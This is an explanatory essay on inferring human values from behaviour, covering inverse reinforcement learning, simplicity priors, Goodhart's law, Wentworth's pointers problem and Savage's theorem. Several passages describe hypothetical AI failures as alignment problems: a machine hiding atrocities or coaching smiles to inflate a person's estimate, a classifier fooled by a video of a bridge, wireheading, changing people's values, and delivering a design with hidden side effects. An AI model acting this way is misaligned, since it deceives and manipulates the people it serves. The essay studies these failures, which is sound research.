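# The pointers problem and inferring human values from behaviour under simplicity priors

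## Utility functions, hidden variables and simplicity: the background

Value learning is the attempt to work out what a person wants, usually from their behaviour, precisely enough for a machine to act on it. It faces two difficulties. The first is that many different combinations of values, beliefs and mistakes can produce the same behaviour. The second is that the things people value, such as a friend's happiness or the health of a forest, are part of each person's picture of the world and may not match anything in a more accurate picture. Writers on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend) call this second difficulty the pointers problem. One might hope that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, will lead to the right answer in both cases. Checking this requires a few tools from decision theory, machine learning and the theory of computation.

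### Utility, policy and regret

A utility function gives each possible state or history of the world a number for how good it is for some agent. Agents rarely know which outcome will follow from an act, so decision theory ranks acts by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability given the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the idea with someone planning a long walk who must decide whether to bring an umbrella, and most of what follows uses the same example.

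Suppose a dry walk without an umbrella is worth 10 to her, a soaking is worth 0, and any walk with an umbrella is worth 8, because umbrellas are a nuisance to carry. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so taking it is better by 1. If the chance of rain is 10%, leaving it has an expected utility of 9, so leaving it is better by 1.

A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation, including situations that never arise. The walker's best policy is to take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. A policy's regret is how much less value it yields than the best policy. If half of all mornings have a 30% forecast and half a 10% forecast, the best policy averages 8.5 per walk and never carrying an umbrella averages 8, a regret of 0.5. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer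 the preferences of irrational agents*, write regret as V\*(s) − V^π(s), where V\*(s) is the value of the best policy from a starting state s and V^π(s) is the value of the policy π that the agent actually follows. Both values are calculated using the true reward function.

Most choices have consequences that unfold over time, and the usual formal setting for these is the Markov decision process. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. The reward function assigns utility at each step. The agent tries to maximise the sum of γ^t × R over all time steps t, so later rewards count for less. The value of an action, written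 Q, is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from taking that action now and acting well afterwards.

### Working back from behaviour to a reward

Reinforcement learning takes a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, instead searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Economists use a closely related method called dynamic discrete choice, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in their survey of both fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest application they know of fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, in order to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Routes the system then recommended were 16–24% better on the project's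 measure of quality.

Any such method needs an assumption about how a reward function turns into behaviour. Perfect optimality is too strict, since a single forgotten umbrella would refute it. The usual choice is noisy rationality (also "Boltzmann rationality"), on which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value):

P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(a′)), where the sum runs over all available actions a′.

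The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. On a morning with a 30% chance of rain, taking the umbrella is better by 1 unit of utility. The walker takes it half the time with β = 0, about 73% of the time with β = 1, and about 95% of the time with β = 3. Mistakes that lose more utility are rarer than those that lose less, which is a large part of the model's appeal.

Inferring values from behaviour reverses this calculation. An observer watches 100 mornings with a 30% forecast and sees the person take an umbrella on 73 of them. The natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so β times the difference in value is about 1, and the observer can infer only that product. The difference could be 1 with β = 1, or equally 10 with β = 0.1, which would describe someone who dreads the rain but chooses carelessly.

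The "noise" in the formula need not mean error. Rawat and Rust trace the formula to economic models in which people always choose what is best for them, but partly for momentary reasons that the observer cannot see. These reasons must follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution for the formula to come out exactly. On that reading, the walker made no mistakes on the 27 mornings without an umbrella; maybe her bag was already heavy. Machine learning researchers derive the same choice probabilities by supposing that the agent deliberately randomises to some degree. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the two models are statistically indistinguishable from records of states and actions.

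People also make systematic mistakes, which an observer who assumes noisy rationality can misread as preferences. If the walker forgets her umbrella nearly every morning, such an observer will conclude that she doesn't mind getting wet. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that noisy rationality fits several sets of human data better than perfect rationality does, but point out that repeated mistakes of the same kind lead to wrong inferences. Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error in the assumed discount rate, or in the assumed effects of actions, can produce very large errors in the inferred reward function.

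### World models and latent variables

So far the walker has been uncertain about rain, which she will eventually see, but much of what people reason about is never visible. A world model is an agent's internal representation of what exists, how it behaves and how actions change it. A latent variable is a variable in that model that the agent infers but never directly observes.

A small medical example has one latent variable, flu, and two observed ones, fever and cough, with an arrow from flu to each symptom. Suppose 5% of people have flu. Of those who have it, 90% have a fever and 80% a cough; of those who don't, 5% have a fever and 10% a cough. Suppose also that the two symptoms are independent given whether someone has flu. The joint probability of flu, fever and cough is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.036, and that of no flu, fever and cough is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00475. The probability that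 a patient with both symptoms has flu is therefore 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.00475), or about 88%.

The 5% is the doctor's prior probability, before she sees the evidence, and the 88% is her posterior probability, after she sees it. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. A laboratory test would add a third observed variable with an arrow from flu, but the doctor would still have to infer flu itself.

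### Simplicity as a prior

The doctor could take her 5% from health statistics. There are no such statistics for a question like "what is this person's reward function?", so a standard proposal is to give simpler answers a higher prior probability.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program, in some chosen language, that outputs it. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very low K, because one line of code prints it. The record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a K near a million, because no program does much better than listing the flips. The complexity of a reward function is the length of the shortest program that takes a state and an action and returns the correct reward. No algorithm can compute K for every object, but the length of any program that outputs an object is an upper limit on its K.

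A simplicity prior gives each hypothesis a starting probability proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the number of bits the hypothesis needs, so every extra bit halves the probability. (For the probabilities to add up to no more than 1, the programs must mark their own endings.) A hypothesis that needs 110 bits starts out 2^10 = 1,024 times less probable than one that needs 100. Evidence can overturn this, since each independent observation that is twice as probable under the longer hypothesis offsets one bit. Ten such observations make the two hypotheses equally probable.

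K depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. It says that for any two general-purpose languages there is a constant c such that the complexities they give to any object differ by at most c. To prove this, we write an interpreter for the second language in the first and put it in front of any program in the second language. The result is a program in the first language that is longer only by the length of the interpreter.

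This is reassuring when the data run to billions of bits and c is a few thousand. It is much less reassuring when two explanations of the same person differ by 10 bits, because changing the language could change which one is shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the constant "can be arbitrarily large", and that someone could design a language that encodes a favoured explanation as "00" and makes every rival enormously long. They restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, and acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem.

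### What data can identify

A kind of data identifies a hypothesis if an unlimited amount of it would single that hypothesis out from its rivals. This fails whenever two hypotheses agree on the probability of every possible observation. If two viruses caused fever and cough at exactly the same rates, a million patients' symptoms would not help a doctor tell which virus was going round. Kang notes that if two reward functions lead to the same policy, the data have the same distribution under both, so no method of estimation can separate them. The likelihood ratio stays at 1, so the posterior odds stay equal to the prior odds. A 10-bit advantage in simplicity is then decisive, however much behaviour the observer collects.

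Reward functions that share a policy are easy to come by. If the observer assumes perfect optimality, then a reward function that is constant everywhere fits any behaviour whatever, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, because an agent with nothing to gain may as well do anything. Noisy rationality rules that one out for anyone whose choices aren't uniformly random, but a large family survives. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and change the reward to

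R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × (the expected Φ of the next state).

The agent's reward now also includes Φ of its current state minus the discounted Φ of the next state. Over a whole history these terms cancel, apart from Φ of the starting state, which no later choice can affect, so the policy stays the same. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with showing that this kind of change to the reward is the only ambiguity left when the discount rate and the effects of actions are known and the choice rule holds.

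Skalse and Abate find that this ambiguity is harmless as long as the learnt reward function is used only in the environment where the observer learnt it, but it isn't guaranteed to be harmless in a new one. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case, in which the observer sets the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This reward function fits the record perfectly but may fail once the consequences of actions change. Rawat and Rust also report a partial solution from Cao and colleagues, who proved that watching the same agent in two sufficiently different environments identifies the reward up to a constant, provided the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices.

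### Why nearly right may not be good enough

A roughly correct utility function may not be good enough, because of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, exam results track knowledge fairly well until students have strong enough reasons to cheat.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in small simulated worlds such as grids and branching trees. They drew a "true" reward function at random and blended it with a second one to make proxies at various distances from it. They then optimised each proxy increasingly hard while tracking the true reward. In 19.3% of experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. This suggests that the effect can occur without a specially constructed example, though the figure doesn't estimate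 how often real proxies would fail, because the worlds were simple and the rewards random.

Whether optimising a proxy hard gives good results depends largely on its rare, large errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models optimisation as keeping only the cases where the proxy scores above a threshold, then raising the threshold. The top scorers are mostly good if huge errors are much rarer than hugely good outcomes, but mostly overrated if huge errors are more common than such outcomes. In the worst regime, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes, further optimisation lowers the expected true value. An inferred utility function therefore needs to have low regret even after a machine has optimised it hard, which is a stronger requirement than agreeing with the true function on ordinary cases. Skalse and Abate warn that two reward functions can be numerically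 close and still favour very different things.

### Which behaviour expresses value, and what the values are about

The walker who leaves her umbrella at home on every wet morning may like the rain, or she may be forgetful. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* reduces the puzzle to a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a second button until the next flip. The machine may want the first button pressed, with the switch overriding that preference. It may want the second pressed, with the switch allowing it to act on that preference. Or the switch may change what it wants, so that it acts rationally throughout. Everyone can read the machine's complete program, so further observation can't show which account of its values is right. For people, the question is which parts of their behaviour express their values and which are errors.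 Researchers pose it formally by splitting a policy into a reward function and a "planner", which contains all of the person's rationality and bias.

A complete answer would still leave open what the values are about. A reward function takes states as its input, and Skalse and Abate note that inverse reinforcement learning generally has to assume that the observer already has the list of states. The walker's states are the ones in her own world model. If she dreads catching flu, her dread is about a latent variable in that model. A virologist's model may have no such variable, only a dozen viruses, some of which would give the walker the symptoms she has in mind and some of which she wouldn't notice. An observer could know exactly how much she dreads flu and still not know which of those infections she would want to avoid.

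## The pointers problem: values defined over a person's own model of the world

The walker's dread of flu is about a variable in her own model of the world, and a machine trying to help her needs to know what, if anything, that variable stands for. The best-known account of this problem is *The Pointers Problem* (2020), a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth on LessWrong, a forum where a lot of alignment research first appears. His thesis, which is also the post's subtitle, is that human values are a function of humans' latent variables.

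Wentworth makes his argument for an idealised person who has no biases and reasons perfectly about probability. He admits that this ties his definitions to one particular model of a person. But it also means that any remaining problems can't come from irrationality, and several failures that look unrelated turn out to have the same cause.

### An ideal agent with hidden variables

The idealised person is a Bayesian agent, who updates her probabilities on evidence as the doctor did in the flu example. Her world model is a causal graph, which is a set of variables X with arrows running from causes to effects and never in a loop. She chooses the action that maximises

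E[u(X) | do(X_a = x_a)],

where E is the expected value by her own probabilities, u is her utility function, X_a is the variable for her action and x_a is the action she is considering. The "do" means that she sets the variable herself and doesn't merely observe it. If she tends to visit a friend when the friend already has good news, then visits and happiness go together for reasons that have nothing to do with the visits. The "do" discards that correlation and keeps only what a visit would cause. Wentworth also assumes a clean boundary between the agent and the world, so that she needn't model her own brain as one more object in it.

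Suppose the walker thinks her friend has an 80% chance of being happy this evening if she visits and a 60% chance if she stays at home. Her friend's happiness adds 10 to her utility, and the trip lowers it by 1. Visiting has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 and staying at home has 0.6 × 10 = 6, so she visits. This is an ordinary decision problem, except that she will never observe her friend's happiness. She will only see whether her friend smiles, and people also smile to be polite.

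Wentworth's key assumption is that most variables in anyone's world model are latent, meaning that people infer them rather than observe them directly, as with the friend's happiness. People infer trees, rocks, cars and other people from the light that reaches their eyes and the vibrations that reach their ears. Describing the world in more detail doesn't avoid this, because atoms are latent too. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. People care about trees and friends far more than about patterns of light, so their utility depends mostly on things they infer.

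### Valuing what one never thinks about

People also seem to care about far more than they could represent, such as the welfare of billions of strangers. Wentworth explains this with the programming idea of lazy evaluation. In a later review of his post, he concedes that he should have explained lazy evaluation separately, because it seems obvious only once understood.

An agent is part of the world, so its memory must be smaller than the world it is trying to represent. Its world model can store general rules about what people and cities are like, then fill in the details of a particular person or city only when they are needed. Programs can handle infinite lists in a similar way. One line of code can define the list of all even numbers, and the program computes a particular entry only when it is needed.

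An agent can evaluate utility lazily as well. Let u = f(X₁) + f(X₂) + … + f(Xₙ), with one term for each living person's welfare, and suppose a decision affects only person 3. The other terms stay the same whatever the agent does, so she only has to compare f(X₃) across her options. Wentworth's example is a random person in Mumbai, whose happiness he values but never has to think about, since nothing he does affects it in a way he could predict. The shortcut is this simple only because each person's welfare has a separate term. Someone who cared about equality would need at least a rough idea of what everyone else had before she could value a gift to person 3.

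An agent can therefore have a definite utility function without ever computing it. For the same reason, we may learn nothing from her choices about how much she values people she will never meet or affect.

### The actual state of things

The walker values her friend's happiness itself, which is distinct from her estimate of it. Suppose the friend smiles 90% of the time when happy and 50% of the time when not. If the friend smiles during the visit, the walker's probability that she is happy rises from 80% to 0.72 / 0.82, or about 88%. If the friend doesn't smile, it falls to 0.08 / 0.18, or about 44%. Weighted by how often each happens, these average to the original 80%, as they should.

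A machine whose goal is to raise the walker's estimate can easily do so by coaching the friend to smile every time. As long as the walker doesn't find out, she will leave every visit 88% confident, but her friend will be no happier than before. The walker would surely object if she knew.

One commenter on Wentworth's post offered another explanation for such objections, that we care whether a friend is really happy only because illusions tend to break and we would be upset later. Wentworth's review gives a counterexample. If you paid someone to engrave your name on a plaque and attach it to a spacecraft leaving the solar system, you would mind if they left your name off, even though you would never find out. Future disappointment can't explain why you would mind. Wentworth came to the example through the theory of the firm, the branch of economics that studies why companies exist and how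 they organise themselves. He had noticed that incentives break down when nobody can tell, even in hindsight, what happened. He then realised that people sometimes can't tell in hindsight how good an outcome was either. The mathematics of expected utility doesn't require anyone to ever learn the utility they got.

### Variables that exist only in the model

Wentworth's other claim, which is in tension with this one, is that the things people value are variables in their world models and may have no definition outside those models. The inputs to a person's utility function are things like friends and trees, and a person can be wrong about which such things exist. The inputs can't be complete physical descriptions of the world, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. Wentworth even calls talk of his values "actually being satisfied" a type error, a programmer's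 term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing, such as dividing a word by two.

Both claims are hard to give up. If the walker wants her friend to actually be happy, there must be some rule for determining the value of "my friend's happiness" from the state of the world, but her utility function doesn't contain one. The pointers problem is to find that rule. Wentworth asks "what functions of what variables (if any)" in the environment, or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in the agent's model. Solving the problem also requires defining "correspond" precisely enough to give a machine an objective.

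The word "functions" matters because a referent needn't be a single variable. A cook's "temperature", for example, corresponds to an average over the motions of an enormous number of molecules. The words "if any" matter at least as much, because something in a person's model may have no referent at all. LessWrong's wiki entry, *the pointers problem*, credits Wentworth with introducing the concept and explains it as the search for a function that takes the chair in a model to the chair in reality. That is a good first picture, but it assumes that the chair in the model corresponds to something real.

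Latent variables feel, to the person who has them, like things in the world that she can find out about rather than like variables, which is why Wentworth calls them "pointers". He thinks some do point to something. For example, an alien with a very different world model could still notice that trees form a repeating pattern, and that it could learn about the others by examining one. He doubts that "ghost" or "perpetual motion machine" points to anything.

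### Whose model should the assistant use?

To maximise the walker's utility, a machine needs a world model that predicts the results of its actions. If it uses her model, her utility function is well defined, but the machine will repeat her mistakes. If she believes that flu comes from getting cold, it will buy her blankets and ignore vaccines. If it uses its own model, it will predict well, but that model, like the virologist's, may have no variable for flu, so her utility function will be missing an input.

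Keeping a copy of her model inside the machine's own, as part of its picture of her, would not solve the problem. The machine could then calculate what she would think of any outcome, but that is still only her estimate, so it would still accept the coached smile.

Better engineering doesn't obviously help. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had already warned that a person's value function is a latent variable in the machine's model, so errors in that model can badly distort the inferred values. Wentworth thinks the problem is worse, because the inputs to the value function are latent variables in the person's model, which designers can't choose. Even a machine with a perfect model of the world would have to deal with the person's concepts that don't fit that model.

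The difficulty also affects what it means to learn someone's values. Wentworth compares a machine with no notion of the other agent's variables to one trying to imitate grep, a text-search program, without any text or any way to receive it.

### The hidden atrocity

Wentworth's opening example is a machine that tries to learn what someone wants by asking her to rank possible worlds. Nobody can inspect a whole world, so the machine shows her a sample of photographs, videos or descriptions from each. Two of the worlds differ only in that one contains a genocide, in a country that the news ignores. Unless the machine has already learned that this difference matters, the samples probably won't show it, and she will rank the two worlds about equally. In a few other worlds, the killings reach the news, a picture of a mass grave gets into the sample, and she ranks those worlds low.

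A machine that takes these rankings at face value will conclude that she dislikes news of mass graves. That hypothesis fits the data better than the true one, that she hates genocide, because someone who hated genocide and could see everything would not have ranked the first two worlds equally. The machine then has a reason to hide killings but little reason to prevent them. In Wentworth's notation, it has maximised E[u(X)], her estimate, when she wanted it to maximise u(X).

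An obvious fix is to skip the pictures, describe the actions the machine could take, and ask her to rank those. The machine would then maximise E[u(X) | do(X_AI = x_AI)], where X_AI is the machine's action. The expectation has to be taken under her model, because u is defined only there. Wentworth allows that this might work for someone with an accurate model, unlimited computing power, and exact knowledge of where the machine's actions fit into that model. Real people can't trace all the effects of an action and are often wrong about the ones they do trace. Some actions have no place in their models at all, as genetic engineering would have had none in a medieval farmer's.

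It also isn't clear what it would mean for the walker's model to be accurate. We normally judge a model by how well it predicts what we observe, but this one would need to be accurate about latent variables, and we would first have to know what those variables refer to. Wentworth points out that his own diagnosis of the atrocity case has the same gap, because the complaint that the machine acted on her estimate instead of the real value assumes that there is a real value. Few people will doubt this when the victims of a genocide are concerned, but it is easier to doubt in his other main case.

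### The happiness of ghosts

Suppose someone values the happiness of ghosts. Like the walker with her friend, she wants them to actually be happy, and her believing they are happy isn't enough. What should a machine do for her if there are no ghosts?

The natural reply is that the machine should do nothing and nothing is lost. Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, accepts this in the ghost case, since nobody has to worry about whether ghosts are sad if there aren't any. One commenter on Wentworth's post similarly wrote that he could want ghosts to be happy if they exist without believing in them. Another thought a machine that shared people's mistaken aims would waste some effort, as people already do, but would be no more dangerous as a result.

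Demski, another alignment researcher, thinks that Wentworth had a harder problem in mind, and he strengthens the example to show it. In his version, you and almost everyone you know try to please the ghosts of your ancestors, and this is how you explain why people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives. If you learn that there are no ghosts, you lose your stated reason for most of your morality.

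A sufficiently good learner could handle even this. You presumably have dispositions about how you would react to the news, and a machine with a good enough model of you could predict your reaction and serve the values you would end up with. So Demski adds the condition that you don't trust your own reaction. The news would throw your beliefs into confusion, and though you would eventually settle on something, you have no reason now to think it would be good. You would want to work out how a wiser version of yourself would respond, and a machine that simply acted on your first reaction would be doing you a disservice. As Demski puts it, "you need philosophical help to figure out how to update."

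People may rarely be in this position. One commenter on Demski's post argued that most of a person's motives, such as protecting her family, don't depend on any belief about ghosts and would survive without it. This is plausible for real people. A mother who says she loves her children because the ancestors require it would probably go on loving them if she stopped believing in the ancestors. Demski takes the case seriously mainly because he sees ghosts as an extreme instance of something common. Hardly anything that people value appears in a fundamental description of the physical world, so a machine might predict the world very well using quite different concepts. A commenter replied that tables needn't be fundamental for him to want more of them, and that it takes a very strong scepticism to think that almost none of our concepts could be adjusted to fit a better picture of the world.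 Demski agreed, and said he was concerned about machines that aren't designed to make this adjustment. It remains in dispute how often the adjustment will be easy, as it is for tables, or hard, as it is for the ancestors.

### Where the name came from

Wentworth took the name from Demski's earlier posts but said he wasn't completely sure that he and Demski meant the same thing by it. Demski had written three posts under the title "Stable Pointers to Value" about how to "robustly point at what we want", and later collected them with others in *Alternate Alignment Ideas* (2019).

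In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Demski imagines teaching a machine to build bridges from labelled examples. If the machine learns to classify camera images, it can succeed by playing a video of a bridge in front of its own camera. A better design first learns a model of the world, purely to predict well, and then learns a classifier that takes the model's state as input. Playing a video should then fail, because the model represents a screen, not a bridge. If the machine's understanding of physics improves, it can relearn the classifier from the original examples.

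The better design still has a serious flaw. "A bridge is whatever the people labelled as a bridge in this training set" fits the examples at least as well as the intended meaning does, and better wherever the people made mistakes. More examples can't rule this hypothesis out, since it will fit their labels too. Demski tentatively proposed having people judge imaginary situations in which nobody is labelling anything.

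Demski returned to pointers in *Embedded Agency* (2019), written with Scott Garrabrant, which surveys the difficulties that arise because an agent is part of the environment it reasons about. Wentworth assumes a clean boundary between agent and environment, which removes these difficulties. The pointers problem remains, so it doesn't depend on them.

Kosoy and Demski disagreed about how much Wentworth added. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, reviewed his post and judged the question important but not very new, since Peter de Blanc had posed much the same one for a single agent that revises its own model. She also thought the post did little to show that causal graphs were a better way to approach it. Demski thought Wentworth had found a new and better way to put the problem, as a direct clash between valuing actual states and valuing latent variables.

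### Five problems under one name

Demski found that people who discussed Wentworth's post often had different problems in mind, and his 2021 post distinguishes five. He treats Goodhart's law as the background to all five. The example of the walker and her friend can illustrate each one.

**Amplified values.** The walker can't evaluate a whole world. Even a perfect simulation of her, used as a judge, would pick the worlds that look best to her, even if they aren't good, which Demski calls the problem of siren worlds. The machine should judge as she would with much more time and ability, but it is hard to say what that means. Wentworth, commenting on Demski's post, thought the problem was harder still. In his view, people probably never evaluate their values at all, even imprecisely, and only compare actions whose effects differ in fairly simple ways. Amplifying someone's values would then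 mean comparing actions whose effects differ in complicated ways.

**Compressed pointers.** A machine could aim at "whatever the walker wants" before it has learned what that is, much as an executor can promise to carry out a will before reading it. This goal may be far simpler than the walker's own values. It is hard to design a training signal that picks out only her wants, and the bridge labels show how such a signal can go wrong.

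Even unlimited data may leave many candidates for the walker's utility function. Demski cites Armstrong's argument that a simplicity prior doesn't rule them out, and that a machine could even learn her values with the sign reversed.

**Ontology mismatch.** Suppose the machine has correctly learned that the walker's utility depends on her friend's happiness, and by how much. Its own model of the friend may still contain hundreds of interacting processes and no variable for happiness. Demski's example is depression, which may be a cluster of symptoms that reinforce one another. He traces the problem to people adopting latent variables because they make prediction easier, and then treating them as things that exist and matter.

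**Wireheading and manipulation.** In what Demski calls the easy version, the machine takes control of its own reward signal. In the hard version, it changes people's values to ones that are easier to satisfy, perhaps by getting the walker to stop caring about her friend. It can then do very well by her new values. Demski considers this mostly independent of ontology mismatch, though a bad solution to that problem could give a machine more reason to do it.

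Demski reads Wentworth as mainly describing ontology mismatch, with some of the amplified values problem mixed in through lazy evaluation. The hidden atrocity case is mostly about amplification, because the person has the right concept and only lacks the capacity to check every world for it. The plain ghost case is about mismatch, and Demski's version of it involves both problems.

### Having the concept and aiming at it

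One commenter on Wentworth's post thought it conflated two problems. He argued that an advanced AI would probably understand English very well, so people could find the variable in its model that corresponds to "happiness" by describing happiness to it. They would still have to make the AI care about that variable, which he suggested calling the motivation problem. He imagined a long conversation after which a human and an alien agree on exactly what human happiness is, but the alien still doesn't care about it. If this is a pointers problem, it is very different from the one posed by a child who believes in ghosts. What counts as a pointer would also depend on the alien, since one might obey clear instructions, another might need rewards, and a third might change only through brain surgery.

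Wentworth answered that a concept existing inside a machine makes a pointer to it possible but doesn't supply one. Suppose he has trained a machine to maximise how often he presses a button, and promises to press it in return for a fusion generator design. The machine may know exactly what he wants and still give him a design with side effects that he probably won't notice until after he has pressed the button. He thought the alien examples all posed the same problem. The instructions must cover everything the alien wouldn't guess, the rewards must favour the right thing in every relevant respect, and the surgeon must find the right neurons. On his account, alignment as a whole means getting an AI to do what he means. The pointers problem is roughly the part that involves specifying what he means well enough, assuming that something else will make the AI follow the specification.

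This problem is broader than the one in his post. His post defines the problem as finding what corresponds to the variables in a person's model, and the commenter seems right that a shared understanding of happiness would solve that problem for happiness. The broader problem is still real. In Demski's example, the machine could have a perfect concept of a bridge, and the labels would still fit "whatever people labelled as a bridge" at least as well as they fit that concept.

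Another commenter, writing after the release of GPT-4, argued that language models had more or less solved the problem in practice, since when someone asks for the butter, the system identifies the right butter and passes it. This is decent evidence that machines trained on human writing learn many human concepts, which makes the worst forms of mismatch less likely for everyday things. It is weaker evidence about the broader problem, because anyone can see whether the butter has arrived, but the person who asked for the generator doesn't know where to look for its flaws.

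## Beliefs and utilities cannot be read separately from choices

A machine that could match each of the walker's concepts to something in the world would still have to find out how much she cares about each thing, mostly by watching what she does. Her choices don't settle this, even if she is perfectly rational. They can't show how much she values things she can't affect. Where she can affect something, they show only the combined effect of how likely she thinks each outcome is and how much she values it.

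### Things that choices can't affect

Wentworth's example in *The Pointers Problem* is a stranger in Mumbai. Let Z be the stranger's welfare, and suppose that nothing a person does changes the probabilities of Z. Adding any function g(Z) to her utility function changes the expected utility of every action by the same amount, E[g(Z)], so she acts exactly as before. The function could give +10, 0 or −10 if the stranger does well. A complete record of her behaviour is therefore equally consistent with her caring about him, being indifferent to him and wishing him harm.

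This does no harm as long as she acts for herself. But a machine acting for her may be able to affect people she can't, and it won't be able to learn from her behaviour how to treat them.

She could give money to a charity that works in Mumbai. That would give her a way to help the stranger, and her donation would be evidence that she cares. But a small donation could mean that she cares a little and trusts the charity, or that she cares a lot and doubts the money will arrive.

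### Two people who leave offerings

The same ambiguity is easier to see with numbers. Suppose someone loses 1 unit of utility by leaving an offering for an ancestor's ghost. If the ghost exists, pleasing it gives her v units, and if it doesn't, the offering achieves nothing. (What her idea of a ghost refers to is a separate problem.) If she believes the ghost exists with probability p, she will leave the offering whenever p × v is more than 1.

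Suppose a believer thinks the ghost exists with probability 0.5 and values pleasing it at 3, while a sceptic thinks it exists with probability 0.05 and values pleasing it at 30. The expected value of pleasing the ghost is 1.5 for both, so both leave any offering they value at less than 1.5 and refuse to leave any they value at more. We therefore can't tell from their offerings which of them is the believer.

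Now suppose both see evidence that is four times as likely if ghosts exist as if they don't. The believer's odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, so her probability rises to 0.8 and her product to 2.4. The sceptic's odds go from 1:19 to 4:19, so her probability rises to 4/23, or about 0.17, and her product to about 5.2. If leaving an offering lowers utility by 3, the sceptic will now leave one and the believer won't.

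A machine that served these two people using its own beliefs would need to distinguish the believer from the sceptic. If it put the probability of ghosts at 30%, an offering would be worth 0.9 to the believer, which is less than the basic offering costs, and 9 to the sceptic, which is nine times the cost.

### The choices that the theorems require

Decision theory has theorems that recover utilities from choices. The one proved by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern uses choices between lotteries with known probabilities. In the umbrella example, a dry walk without an umbrella was worth 10, a soaking 0 and a walk with an umbrella 8. An observer could find the value of 8 by offering the walker a choice between a walk with an umbrella and a lottery between the other two outcomes. The walker will be indifferent when the lottery gives her an 80% chance of the dry walk. If her preferences over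 all such lotteries meet the theorem's consistency conditions, they determine her whole utility function, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

This works because the observer announces the probabilities, so the walker's own beliefs don't affect the choice. But the observer must then be able to run the lottery, which rules out cases like offering the sceptic a 50% chance that her ancestor's ghost is pleased.

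Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem recovers beliefs as well as utilities, without needing stated probabilities. Savage defines an act as a rule that assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. If someone would rather receive $100 if it rains than $100 if a coin lands heads, she presumably thinks rain is more likely than heads. Given enough such comparisons, and preferences that satisfy Savage's postulates, the theorem yields a unique probability function and a utility function that is again unique apart from its zero and unit.

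The comparisons have to cover every possible act, where an act assigns a consequence to each state. With only 10 consequences and 20 states there are 10^20 acts, and Savage's postulates require infinitely many states. Many of these acts are also impossible, which is a more basic problem. They include "constant" acts, which have the same consequence in every state. If one consequence is that the ancestor's ghost is pleased, then some act must please the ghost even in states where there are no ghosts.

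Using sums of money as the consequences avoids this contradiction, because a person can receive $100 whether or not there are ghosts. But the observer then has to assume something about how much the money would be worth to the person in each state.

### Mr Smith's bets

The economist Robert Aumann raised this difficulty in a letter to Savage, and *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) works through several versions of his example. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and an observer wants to learn his opinion of her chances by offering him bets.

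Suppose he thinks her chance of survival is 50%, but he would enjoy money only half as much if she died. A bet that pays 100 if she survives is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, and one that pays 100 if she dies is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. He will bet exactly like someone who would enjoy money equally in either case and thinks survival is twice as likely as death. His choices satisfy all of Savage's postulates, and the theorem gives his probability that she survives as 2/3. If he would be so devastated by her death that money would mean nothing to him, the theorem gives that probability as 1.

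The general reason is a line of algebra. Write p(s) for a person's probability of state s, and u(s, x) for the utility of consequence x in that state. Let q be any other set of probabilities that gives every state some chance. Then

p(s) × u(s, x) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s) × u(s, x)].

The square brackets contain a new utility function which, combined with q, leads to the same choices as p combined with u. Savage's theorem singles out one pair by adopting the convention that each consequence has the same utility in every state. Baccelli explains that the postulates guarantee that such a pair exists, but not that it describes what the person really believes. Without the convention, the bets show only which events have a probability above zero, and they may not show even that for an event like the one that would devastate Mr Smith.

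Savage wanted to describe the consequences more fully, so that "$50 and the operation succeeded" would be a different consequence from "$50 and the operation failed". Baccelli objects that this brings back impossible acts, including one whose consequence is "$50 and the operation succeeded" even when the operation fails. Tsakas (2025) reports in *Belief identification by proxy* that Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

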